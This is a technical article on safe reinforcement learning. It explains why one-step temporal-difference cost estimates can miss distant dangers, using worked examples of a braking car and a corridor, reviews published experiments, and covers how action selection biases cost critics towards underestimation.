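# Short-sighted safety estimates in reinforcement learning: one-step temporal-difference targets, longer horizons and what they cost

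## How a learning agent estimates future danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting and receiving numerical scores for the results. Engineers use it for tasks such as controlling walking robots, charging vehicles and automated driving. In some of these tasks, a bad decision can break a machine or injure somebody, so the agent often also learns an estimate of danger, which is a number for how much harm lies ahead in a given situation.

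A common way to train the estimate is to use the outcome of the next step and rely on the estimate itself for everything after that. This takes little computation and often works, but it can leave the agent short-sighted, with a low danger estimate when harm is already certain but still thirty or forty steps away. Researchers have proposed several remedies. Most of them include more of the future in each update, which causes other problems.

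### States, actions, rewards and costs

At each discrete step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. For example, an agent might drive a car towards a wall. The state is the car's distance to the wall and its speed, and the actions are to brake, coast or accelerate. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds. An episode is one run, from the start until the car stops or hits the wall. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns to drive by changing this policy.

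The state has to include both distance and speed, because a distance of 30 metres is harmless at walking pace but can be fatal at motorway speed. The theory assumes that the state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future (the Markov property). Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone controller that observes the demand from its users but not its battery level, and so cannot make good decisions about charging.

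After each action the agent receives a reward, a number for how well the task is going. For the car this might be a few points for every metre of progress. Safety violations can be included in the reward as a large penalty, but much of the field has the environment report them in a separate number, called the cost. Here the cost is 1 when the car hits the wall and 0 at every other step. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a chosen threshold. The usual method subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight, which rises for as long as the policy's expected total cost is above the threshold.

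The discount factor, $\gamma$ (gamma), sets how much delayed rewards and costs count in a total over a long future. It is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward or cost by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 that arrives 33 steps from now counts as $0.99^{33}$, or about 0.72. Discounting also keeps the total finite. A cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

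### Safe now and safe from now on

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. It needs 4 seconds, or 40 steps, to stop, and covers $v^2/2a = 400/10 = 40$ metres in that time. At 39 metres from the wall, the agent has incurred no cost because the car hasn't hit anything, but a crash is already certain. Even with full braking from that point, the car reaches the wall during the 34th step, at about 3 m/s.

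The decisive choice came earlier, at 41 metres, where full braking would stop the car with a metre to spare. If the car coasts for one step instead, it reaches 39 metres, where it can no longer stop in time. Coasting has no immediate cost, so an agent that judged actions only by their immediate cost would have no reason to prefer braking.

A state like the one at 39 metres is unrecoverable, meaning that no violation has happened yet but every available course of action ends in one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give this definition in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* and illustrate it with two cars approaching a pedestrian, one of which can still stop in time. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes such states as a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning. A designer can say which states count as violations, which is all that Thomas and colleagues assume,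 but identifying the states that inevitably lead there requires knowing how the system moves. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) divides all states into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe ones. Humans define only the unsafe region, and the rest follows from the dynamics. If a wet road cuts the car's braking to 4 m/s each second while the wall stays in the same place, the stopping distance grows to 50 metres and ten metres of formerly safe road become unrecoverable.

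Unrecoverable states also differ in how soon a violation occurs. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if a violation will follow within k steps whatever the agent does. The car at 39 metres is 34-irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues point out that this number has an upper limit for a car, since the agent never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop completely. At 20 m/s, stopping takes 40 steps.

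Danger also depends on the policy controlling the car. If the car is at 60 metres, still moving at 20 m/s, and its policy never brakes, it will crash in three seconds, even though a better policy would stop it with 20 metres to spare. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) calls a state feasible under a policy if that policy will never violate a constraint from there, and distinguishes this from being safe at the present moment. The danger estimates that agents learn from experience mostly depend on the policy in this way, so the estimate for a state can be high early in training and low later, and be correct both times.

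### The value function and its Bellman equation

The value function of a policy assigns to each state the total the agent can expect from there onwards. For cost, with $c_0$ as the cost of the coming step, $c_1$ as that of the step after it, and so on, it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything random in the environment and the policy. This is the ordinary value function of reinforcement learning with cost in the place of reward, as *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A close relative, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, gives the expected total after a particular action $a$ in state $s$, with the policy in charge from then on.

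Agents have to approximate these functions, now usually with a neural network. The learned function is called a critic, and a cost critic estimates long-run cost. In the car example, the only cost is a single 1 at the crash, so without discounting the value of a state would be the probability of a crash. Under full braking with $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value is 0 at 41 metres and 0.72 at 39.

Hao and colleagues object that expected total cost is a crude measure of safety. A policy that crashes once in a hundred episodes can satisfy a threshold on average cost, and the average gives little indication of whether a given action is moving the system towards a state from which it cannot recover. Some methods therefore estimate a safety value, which is the worst safety signal that will occur from a state onwards. The safety signal is a number for each state that is positive when a constraint is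 violated there and otherwise shows how close the state is to a violation.

The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of a state to the value of the next one:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,\right].$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the next step and $s'$ is the state it leads to. The long-run cost from the current state is $c$ plus the discounted long-run cost from $s'$. Bista describes the equation as turning a long-term problem into a condition on single steps. For the doomed car, one can solve it backwards from the wall. The state one step before impact has the value 1, the state before that has 0.99, and the one before that has $0.99^2$. After 33 such multiplications, the state at 39 metres has the value 0.72.

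### The one-step update

An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot do this sum on paper. It can still nudge its estimate towards agreement with the Bellman equation after every step it takes:

$$V(s) := V(s) + \alpha\left[\,c + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right].$$

$V(s)$ is the agent's current estimate for the state it has just left. The agent observes a cost $c$ and a new state $s'$, then looks up its estimate $V(s')$ for that state. The update moves $V(s)$ towards the one-step target, $c + \gamma V(s')$. The target minus $V(s)$ is the temporal-difference error, and the step size $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how much of that error to correct at once. Suppose $V(s) = 0.2$, $V(s') = 0.6$, $c = 0$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The target is $0.99 \times 0.6 = 0.594$, the error is 0.394, and $V(s)$ rises to about 0.24.

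Bootstrapping means using one estimate to correct another. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did something similar in 1959. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) made it a general method and gave the first convergence proofs. Sutton uses the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. A conventional method waits until Saturday and compares each of the week's forecasts with the actual weather.

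The conventional method corresponds to the Monte Carlo target, which is the total cost the agent observes from a state to the end of the episode and includes no estimate. N-step targets lie between the one-step and Monte Carlo targets. They add up the observed costs of n steps and bootstrap from the state that follows. The same choice exists for critics that predict the worst moment. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains such a critic for a walking robot on both one-step targets and the worst clearance over the whole recorded run.

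Monte Carlo and one-step updates give different estimates after the first crash. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, and the car brakes from 39 metres and hits the wall. The Monte Carlo target for the state at 39 metres is 0.72, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ this one crash raises its estimate to about 0.07. With one-step updates made as the car drives, the estimate at 39 metres stays at 0, because the step from there had a cost of 0 and led to a state whose estimate was still 0. Only the estimate for the last state before the wall changes.

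### Why agents bootstrap at all

One reason to use the one-step target despite that example is that it lets an agent learn before an episode ends. A robot that runs for days, or a plant that never shuts down, may produce no complete episodes to learn from. Even where episodes do end, Monte Carlo learning has to store the whole run and wait for the end. Sutton calculated that an incremental method can often run with 1/M as much memory and computing speed, where M is the length of the longest sequence.

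A bigger reason, particularly for rare dangers, is variance, the scatter of the targets around their average. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of meeting ice on the next step and a 10% chance of crashing if it does, so its overall chance of crashing is 1%. Without discounting, the Monte Carlo target is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, and it takes roughly 10,000 episodes to estimate the 1% to within a tenth of its value by averaging. The one-step target is 0.1 when the car meets ice and 0 otherwise, which varies much less, so about 900 episodes are enough. This advantage depends on the estimate for ice already being right, because any error in it carries over to every target that uses it. According to Bista, Monte Carlo targets are right on average but noisy, while one-step targets are steadier but biased for as long as the estimates they use are inaccurate.

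Sutton gives the example of a board game in which a player reaches a new position, then moves into one that has lost 90% of the time in past games, but happens to win. A method that learns from outcomes rates the new position as good, because the only game that included it was a win. A temporal-difference method rates it as bad, because it led to a position that usually loses. Similarly, an agent that slides across ice and happens to stop in time should rate the state that led to the slide as dangerous.

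One-step targets can also reuse old records. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample repeatedly. Much of it is off-policy data, meaning experience from a policy other than the one the agent is now evaluating or improving. A Monte Carlo total from early training measures how dangerous a state was for a driver who braked too late, so it misleads once the driver has improved. But a record that the car coasted at 45 metres, came to 43 and incurred no cost stays accurate however the policy changes. A critic $Q(s,a)$ can learn from that record by using its estimate for the next state and the action the current policy would choose there.

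Reusing stored experience can make the danger estimate too optimistic. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that as an agent gets safer, new uneventful steps push old violations out of its limited buffer. Their agent therefore keeps its failures in a separate small buffer and mixes some into every batch.

### What makes an estimate short-sighted

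A one-step estimate can still cover many steps, because bootstrapping carries an observed failure backwards, first to the state before it, then to the state before that. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses this to spread a walking robot's safety record to earlier states. If the updates continue until, on average, they no longer change the estimate in any state, the estimate satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere. For $\gamma$ below 1, that equation has only one solution, the true discounted cost of the entire future. A fully converged one-step estimate with $\gamma$ near 1 therefore accounts for danger far ahead. It gives the car at 39 metres the same 0.72 that infinitely many Monte Carlo episodes would.

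Hao and colleagues define a measure of danger that, in its simplest form, is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps before the first violation. They prove that each application of the one-step equation to all states shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, whatever the starting guess. They also trained a neural network on one-step targets in an emergency-braking task with distance and speed as the state. The boundary it learned between safe and doomed states closely followed the true stopping-distance curve over most of the range, and strayed mainly where the agent had explored little. This shows that one-step learning can find a distant danger, but because the problem is small and fully deterministic, it provides little evidence of how reliably the method would do so on a complicated robot.

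Such an estimate can miss a distant danger for three reasons, each with a different remedy. One is slow or corrupted learning. Information about the crash may not yet have spread back the 34 steps to the state where it is needed, or network errors may have distorted it on the way, since each state's target includes the error in the next state's estimate. More training can in principle fix this.

More training does not help if the discount factor is too low or the look-ahead window is too short. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value for the car at 39 metres is only 0.03, so even a perfectly trained critic will output 0.03. A look-ahead window is the fixed number of future steps over which a safety check or critic predicts failure. A check that covers 20 steps will pass the braking car at 39 metres, because the crash comes in the 34th. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety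 Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tests windows of different lengths on legged robots and finds that longer windows prevent more of these failures, but make training harder and can cause overcaution when conditions change.

The remaining cause is error that makes actions look safer than they are. Estimates are never exact, and an agent that picks whichever action looks least dangerous will tend to pick actions whose danger it has underestimated. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* guards against one form of this by capping the critic's output, so that it can never rate a state as recoverable when the robot is already violating its safety margin. Such a cap would work for a car that has hit the wall, but at 39 metres there is no violation to detect, so the agent has only the estimate to rely on.

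## Why one-step targets are slow to learn of a distant danger

After its first crash, a car that learns from one-step targets has raised its danger estimate only for the last state before the wall. Further crashes will raise the estimate at 39 metres, and in a simple case we can calculate how many are needed.

### A corridor with a cost at the end

In a simple example, an agent walks through a corridor in one direction, one state per step. The last step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. There is no discounting, so the true value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0, and the agent updates each state's estimate as it leaves that state, with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1.

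Let $V_d(k)$ be the estimate, after $k$ episodes, for the state from which the cost arrives on the $d$-th step. When the agent leaves that state, it has not yet updated the next one in this episode. Its target is therefore the estimate that the next state had at the end of the previous episode:

$$V_d(k) = (1-\alpha)\,V_d(k-1) + \alpha\,V_{d-1}(k-1).$$

$V_0$ stands for the cost itself and is always 1.

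Coin tosses follow the same rule. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $\alpha$. There are two ways for $k$ tosses to contain at least $d$ heads. Either the last toss is tails and the earlier tosses already contain $d$ heads, or the last toss is heads and the earlier ones contain at least $d-1$. The probabilities of these two cases add up exactly as in the equation above, and the starting values match too, so

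$$V_d(k) = P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(k,\alpha) \ge d\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimates develop like this:

| Steps to the cost | After 10 episodes | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 400 | Episodes to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 197 |
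| 34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 337 |

At a distance of 20 steps, the estimate is exactly 0 for the first 19 episodes. After the twentieth it is $10^{-20}$, and it takes 197 episodes to reach one half. In general, reaching one half takes about $d/\alpha$ episodes, which is the average number of tosses needed to get $d$ heads from a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. With Monte Carlo targets, every state in the corridor would reach one half after 7 episodes, however far from the cost.

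Discounting multiplies each estimate by $\gamma^{d-1}$ but does not change the waiting time. The car at 39 metres is 34 steps from its crash, so its estimate would need 337 crashes through the same states to get halfway to the correct value of 0.72.

An agent with a replay buffer can store one crash and replay it 337 times instead of crashing 337 times. It could also use a larger step size. With $\alpha = 1$, the cost would move back one full state per episode, but each estimate would then copy its latest target, making it unreliable when outcomes are partly random.

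Many methods that use neural networks add a further delay. To keep the targets stable, they compute them from a second copy of the critic that slowly follows the first. If the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, it lags by about 200 updates, and this lag recurs at each step back from the danger.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* that a neural critic can pass reward information back through an episode in a reasonable time, at least on a family of problems they constructed. Their episodes have $H$ stages, and each update uses a copy of the critic made just after the previous update. If the only reward comes at the end, the last stage starts learning at the first update, the stage before it at the second, and the first stage only at update $H$. An earlier stage can start learning while the later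 estimates are still poor, as it must in practice, where training doesn't wait for one stage to converge before starting on the next. The part of the error that depends on training time shrinks exponentially, at a rate that makes the number of updates needed roughly proportional to the number of stages. However, the setting makes learning easier, because every stage has its own network, so learning about one stage can't disturb another, and the agent collects a fresh batch of random experience for every update.

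### Small errors that add up

With enough episodes, every estimate in the corridor converges to 1. A single neural network may never get that close, because it stores all its estimates in shared parameters and doesn't fit every target exactly. Suppose each backup (the step in which one state's estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it) adds a small constant bias $b$. The error at distance $d$ is then $b$ plus $\gamma$ times the error at distance $d-1$. Added up over the whole distance, this comes to

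$$b\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma},$$

or simply $b \times d$ when $\gamma = 1$.

For the car at 39 metres, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 34 backups, the factor multiplying $b$ is about 29. A bias of $-0.02$ per backup would therefore lower the estimate from 0.72 to 0.14, and a bias of $+0.02$ would make the car far too cautious. If the errors were random, typically 0.02 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them would cancel and the estimate would typically be off by only 0.10.

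An engineer who watches the temporal-difference error during training would not notice the problem. In the biased example, this error is only 0.02 in every state, because each estimate is wrong by nearly the same amount as the next one and most of that shared error cancels when the two are compared.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by comparing the value error, the distance between an estimate and the true value, with the Bellman error, the average temporal-difference error for a given state and action. The Bellman error equals the value error at the present step minus $\gamma$ times the expected value error at the next step. Conversely, the value error is a weighted average of all the Bellman errors ahead, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error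 of about 0.5 and also with one of 100.

Fujimoto and colleagues also found in standard benchmark tasks that a lower Bellman error did not guarantee more accurate value estimates. With a million recorded steps from the policy under evaluation, a method that minimised the Bellman error directly achieved the lowest Bellman error, but its value estimates were worse than those of fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits a critic to one-step targets from a fixed earlier copy. They object to using the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy, not to bootstrapping, and they recommend fitted Q-evaluation, which is itself a one-step method.

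A discount factor close to 1 makes a distant crash count, but it also makes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ large, so errors accumulate over the same distance. Bootstrapping less often reduces this accumulation. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the factor falls to $1/(1-\gamma^h)$ if a critic evaluates blocks of $h$ actions at a time. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and blocks of ten actions, that is about 10 instead of 100. N-step targets also reduce the number of backups, but Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* that these targets introduce bias when later actions in the record were poor.

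### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, designed a small task to test whether errors build up this way in neural networks. Their combination lock has $H$ states in a fixed order and two actions. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward one state and the other sends it back to the start. Every step has a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the final state, so the correct value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The order of the states and the correct actions are random, and the network receives each state only as a string of binary digits, so it has no pattern to exploit and must memorise every answer.

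The experiment compared two versions of DQN, one with one-step targets and the other with 64-step targets. DQN is a standard method in which a neural network estimates the total reward after each action, and the target assumes the best next action. The locks ranged from 256 to 4,096 states, rewards were not discounted, and each agent trained for 5 million updates. In the largest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,095 backups with one-step targets, but only 64 with 64-step targets.

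The two versions need different training data. The one-step agent learned from single steps that covered all states and actions evenly. In the longest lock, by simple division, it would have trained on each combination of state and action about 312,000 times, so lack of data was not the problem. The 64-step agent learned from stretches of 64 steps, each starting in a random state and containing either only correct actions or only incorrect ones. Park and colleagues also tried the one-step agent on those stretches, and it did worse.

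As the lock got longer, the one-step agent's success rate fell much faster than the 64-step agent's. The two had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step agent had much larger value errors. Within an episode, its value errors grew with distance from the end, as the formula for accumulated bias predicts. Park and colleagues then tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the network copy used for targets. These changes helped little or not at all, while the 64-step agent did far better with the default network.

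They conclude that bias accumulates over the backups. That is probably right, but slow spread of information from the end would produce similar results. Where that information has not yet arrived, neighbouring estimates are both near their starting values, so the temporal-difference error is only about 1 even if the value error is in the thousands. Errors would again grow with distance. Lower learning rates, or a copy that changes more slowly, would slow the spread further. The length of training is some evidence against this explanation. The copy moved 0.5% of the way at each update, so by the corridor formula its lag alone would delay the information by about 820,000 updates in the longest lock, well under the 5 million available. But the network also needs time to fit each new target, and the experiment does not measure how much. Park and colleagues say that one-step DQN might eventually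 solve the task with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, and that they can't rule this out by experiment.

The design also makes the longer targets look better than they otherwise would. Ordinary experience usually includes some mistakes after a correct start, but in these records a stretch that starts correctly never does, so the 64-step target for a correct action has no bias from bad actions.

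### A billion recorded steps

In the same work, Park and colleagues looked for the problem in four harder simulated robot tasks from OGBench, a collection of benchmarks for agents that learn from fixed records. A robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes in one task and solve puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons in two others. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. The agents learned from up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times as many as usual.

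SAC+BC trains a critic together with a policy and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Comparing two versions of this method isolates the effect of the targets, because the networks and training objectives were identical except for target length. One version used one-step targets, and the other used 25-step targets for the button puzzles. The table gives the average success rate near the end of training.

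| Task and target length | 1 million steps of data | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buttons, one-step | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 20 buttons, 25-step | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| 24 buttons, one-step | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 24 buttons, 25-step | 0 | 16 | 21 | 36 |

On the 20-button puzzle, a thousand times more data barely improved the one-step agent, which still reached one of the five test goals most of the time and never reached the other four. But with only a million recorded steps, it did better than the agent with longer targets, which failed completely. In the maze, with 100 million recorded steps, the one-step agent succeeded in 36% of attempts and the agent with 50-step targets in 91%.

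With eight cubes, both versions scored 0, even with a billion steps of data. The best score with that much data was 27%, from an agent with no critic. It imitated the records in two stages, first choosing an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. An agent that used the same two stages but picked the intermediate goals with a critic scored 36% with only 100 million steps. So an agent can fail at a long task for reasons unrelated to backups, because even with a perfect critic, the policy must learn a complicated mapping from situations to actions.

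Park and colleagues tested whether the one-step agent simply needed more training. Training it five times longer, for 25 million updates, helped in the maze but made no significant difference in the other three tasks. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters (35 times the default), improved results somewhat on some tasks. Transformers, larger batches and ten critics instead of two did not close the gap either. On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same one-step method improved well with more data, so the implementation had no obvious fault. These results show that the necessary training can exceed what a well-equipped university laboratory is willing to pay for, not that one-step learning would fail with unlimited training. A designer who needs a working safety estimate faces the same kind of limit.

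### Faster ways to carry a cost backwards

Much of the delay in the corridor comes from updating the states in a wasteful order. After the first crash in a corridor of 34 states, replaying 32 of the 34 recorded steps would change nothing, because both the estimate and its target are still 0. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) replays a stored episode backwards, so that the agent updates each state using an estimate it has just updated. *Experience Replay Using Transition Sequences* (2017) applies the same order to sequences with large temporal-difference errors, where updates change the estimates most.

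Updating the states in reverse order removes little of the delay, most of which comes from the small step size. With a step size of 1, a single backward pass would carry the cost through the whole corridor. With a step size of 0.1, each backup passes on only a tenth of the change, so after one backward pass the estimate at distance 20 is again $10^{-20}$. It reaches one half after 178 backward passes, compared with 197 passes in the order of travel, a saving of one pass for every step after the first.

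More ambitious methods therefore change the targets as well, as *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) notes in its survey of backward methods. The best-known example is Episodic Backward Update, which takes a whole stored episode and passes the value of each state back to the states before it. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) tested the method on 49 Atari video games. It matched DQN's mean score, measured relative to human players, with 5% of the experience, and DQN's median score with 10%.

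That large saving suggests that much of the slowness of ordinary one-step learning is avoidable. Backward passes do less to reduce accumulated bias, because they still use the network's estimate at every step and can carry errors back as quickly as costs. These methods are most promising where an agent has seen the danger but has not yet connected it with the earlier states. A better update order helps less if the network has already trained on every step hundreds of thousands of times, as in the combination lock.

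### From reaching goals to avoiding rare costs

All of these experiments measured task performance. None of the robot tasks had a separate cost for safety violations, and a failed attempt did no harm. But backups use the same arithmetic for rewards and costs, and the critic in the OGBench experiments is quite similar to a cost critic. SAC+BC received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a state's value was roughly $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The car's value of $0.99^{33}$ has the same form, with a crash in place of the goal.

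The combination lock is a harder test than the car in one respect. In its first state, the correct and incorrect actions differ in value by only 1, out of a total of about $-4{,}095$. This difference is smallest where the accumulated error is largest, so an error of less than a tenth of a percent can make the agent choose wrongly. The car's critic only has to distinguish 0.72 from 0, so it can be fairly inaccurate and the agent will still choose correctly. Where a late mistake is still partly recoverable, or the danger has only a small probability, the margin is narrower and the lock is a better guide than the car.

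Cost critics have less useful data to learn from. In the OGBench experiments, Park and colleagues could choose the goal for each training example after the fact, and in a fifth of the critic's examples the agent was already at the goal, so the critic had plenty of examples of the event it was supposed to predict. Relabelling can't supply a cost critic with more crashes, because an uneventful drive remains uneventful whatever its label. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which only the final failures have non-zero costs and the critic has to infer the danger of all earlier states from them.

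Its remedy is to spread the cost of a failure over the steps that led to it. Ideally, each step's share would equal the amount by which it raised the probability of a violation. For the car, the step from 41 to 39 metres would get almost the whole cost, so the critic would no longer need to propagate it back from the wall. Each episode's total cost and the best policy stay the same. But a predictor must first estimate which steps raised the probability, which leaves it with part of the original problem.

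If the records contain no violation, the critic can be consistent with all of them and still be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when a relevant step is missing from the data, the value error can be arbitrarily large even if the estimate satisfies the Bellman equation on every recorded step. For example, if the log of the braking car ends just before the impact, an estimate of 0 everywhere fits the log. Longer targets would not help, because every recorded cost is 0.

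*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) works through a problem with a single decision. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. A cost model trained without any examples of the unsafe event predicts a cost of 0 for both, so the agent takes the unsafe action. The environment returns the real cost, and the weight on cost rises after every violation. But the agent multiplies this weight by a predicted cost of 0 for either action, so it has no reason to change its choice.

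With better coverage, one-step learning can do best on rare events. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) studies a method that counts the recorded transitions between states and then solves the Bellman equation for all states at once, so estimates do not have to spread backward slowly. In its examples, the amount of data needed to predict a rare event with a given relative accuracy grows exponentially with the number of states for Monte Carlo estimation, but no faster than the cube of that number for the one-step method. The method can combine one record of a car reaching a slippery bend with another of a car skidding from there, so it does not need to observe many complete crashes.

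Cheng and Weare prove this only for a finite list of states, without a neural network, and when the recorded transitions start from all states in reasonable numbers. When they instead drew the starting states according to how often the system visits them, the error of the one-step method also grew exponentially, and with 80 states the equations usually had no unique solution. They add that the ordinary step-by-step update converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur, even though the records may contain enough information to predict it. A log of everyday driving resembles their unfavourable case because it contains thousands of hours of ordinary traffic and very few of the states that come shortly before a crash.

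## Why estimation errors tend to hide danger

In the corridor example, random errors that were as often positive as negative mostly cancelled out. Errors like these cancel while the critic only evaluates a fixed policy. Once the agent also uses the critic to choose actions, they stop cancelling, because the agent is more likely to choose an action whose cost the critic has underestimated.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

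Suppose an agent can take two actions, each with a true long-run cost of 10. The critic's estimates have independent errors, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so neither estimate is biased. The agent takes the action with the lower estimate. The smaller of two such errors is on average $-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so the estimate for the chosen action is on average

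$$10 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 8.9.$$

Both estimates are too high only one time in four, and the rest of the time the agent acts on an estimate that is too low. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 6.9, while the true cost is still 10.

Errors also lead the agent to pick worse actions. If the second action has a true cost of 12, the agent still picks it 24% of the time. The average true cost of the chosen action is then 10.5, but the average estimate is 9.6.

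Only errors that differ between actions have this effect, because an error that shifts both estimates equally doesn't change the choice. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the shortfall in the first example drops from 1.13 to 0.36. A neural network's errors for similar actions are usually correlated, which reduces the shortfall, but a robot with continuous controls chooses among far more than two actions.

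Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz made this argument about rewards in 1993. Wu, Tang and colleagues apply it to costs in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They point out that the policy is trained to lower estimated cost whenever the weight on cost is above zero. This weight rises when the agent seems to be over its limit, so the bias is strongest when an accurate estimate matters most.

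### How the shortfall reaches earlier states

Bootstrapping makes the 8.9 the target for the state before. If that state also offers two equally good actions, and their estimates have new, independent errors around 8.9, the lower estimate averages about 7.7. After five such choices, without discounting, an estimate that should be 10 has fallen to about 4.4. This is the accumulation of a constant bias described earlier, and choosing the lower estimate each time explains why the bias would be negative. The example exaggerates how fast the estimate falls, because a network's errors in neighbouring states are seldom independent.

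With a table of estimates and enough visits to every state and action, the noise shrinks towards zero and so does the bias.

An agent that is still exploring also gets some correction. If it takes an action because the estimate is too low, it incurs the real cost and the estimate rises, but only after it has committed the violation. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting paradox in which a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes the danger estimate worse and eventually the policy less safe. The separate buffer of failures that Günster and colleagues use is one response to this problem.

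### Why the level matters as well as the ranking

A reward critic has the opposite bias. It tends to overestimate, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate often picks one whose estimate is too high. A standard remedy, from the TD3 algorithm, is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. For a cost critic, the designer has to use the higher estimate, because taking the lower one would make the underestimation worse.

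Overestimating rewards often does little harm. If a reward critic adds 3 to every action's value, the agent makes the same choices as before. Wu and colleagues explain that such an error matters in a cost critic, because the agent compares the critic's estimate with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the policy's true cost is 12 and the critic estimates 9. The agent changes its weight on cost in proportion to the estimate minus the limit. It should raise the weight by two units, but instead lowers it by one and keeps lowering it while the policy is breaking the limit.

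A designer can avoid part of this problem by setting the weight from the costs the agent observes in whole episodes, as long as those episodes come from the current policy. An agent that learns mostly from off-policy data has fewer such episodes, which is one reason it relies on the critic.

### Measuring the gap

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in cost estimates from SAC-Lag, a widely used off-policy method with an adjustable weight on cost. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic underestimated the cost, severely in their view, and the policy did badly at staying within the limit.

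*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two other methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, and averaged over 1,000 episodes instead of 100. It too found consistent, significant underestimation in several environments. Both papers plot the gap as curves without giving its size in numbers, and neither counts the violations it caused.

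These gaps probably have other causes besides selection. CPO and PID Lagrangian learn from fresh runs of the current policy, and their targets don't take a minimum over actions, so selection can affect their estimates only indirectly, through changes to the policy. Slow learning from rare costs would also leave the estimates too low for a while, even if nobody used them to choose actions.

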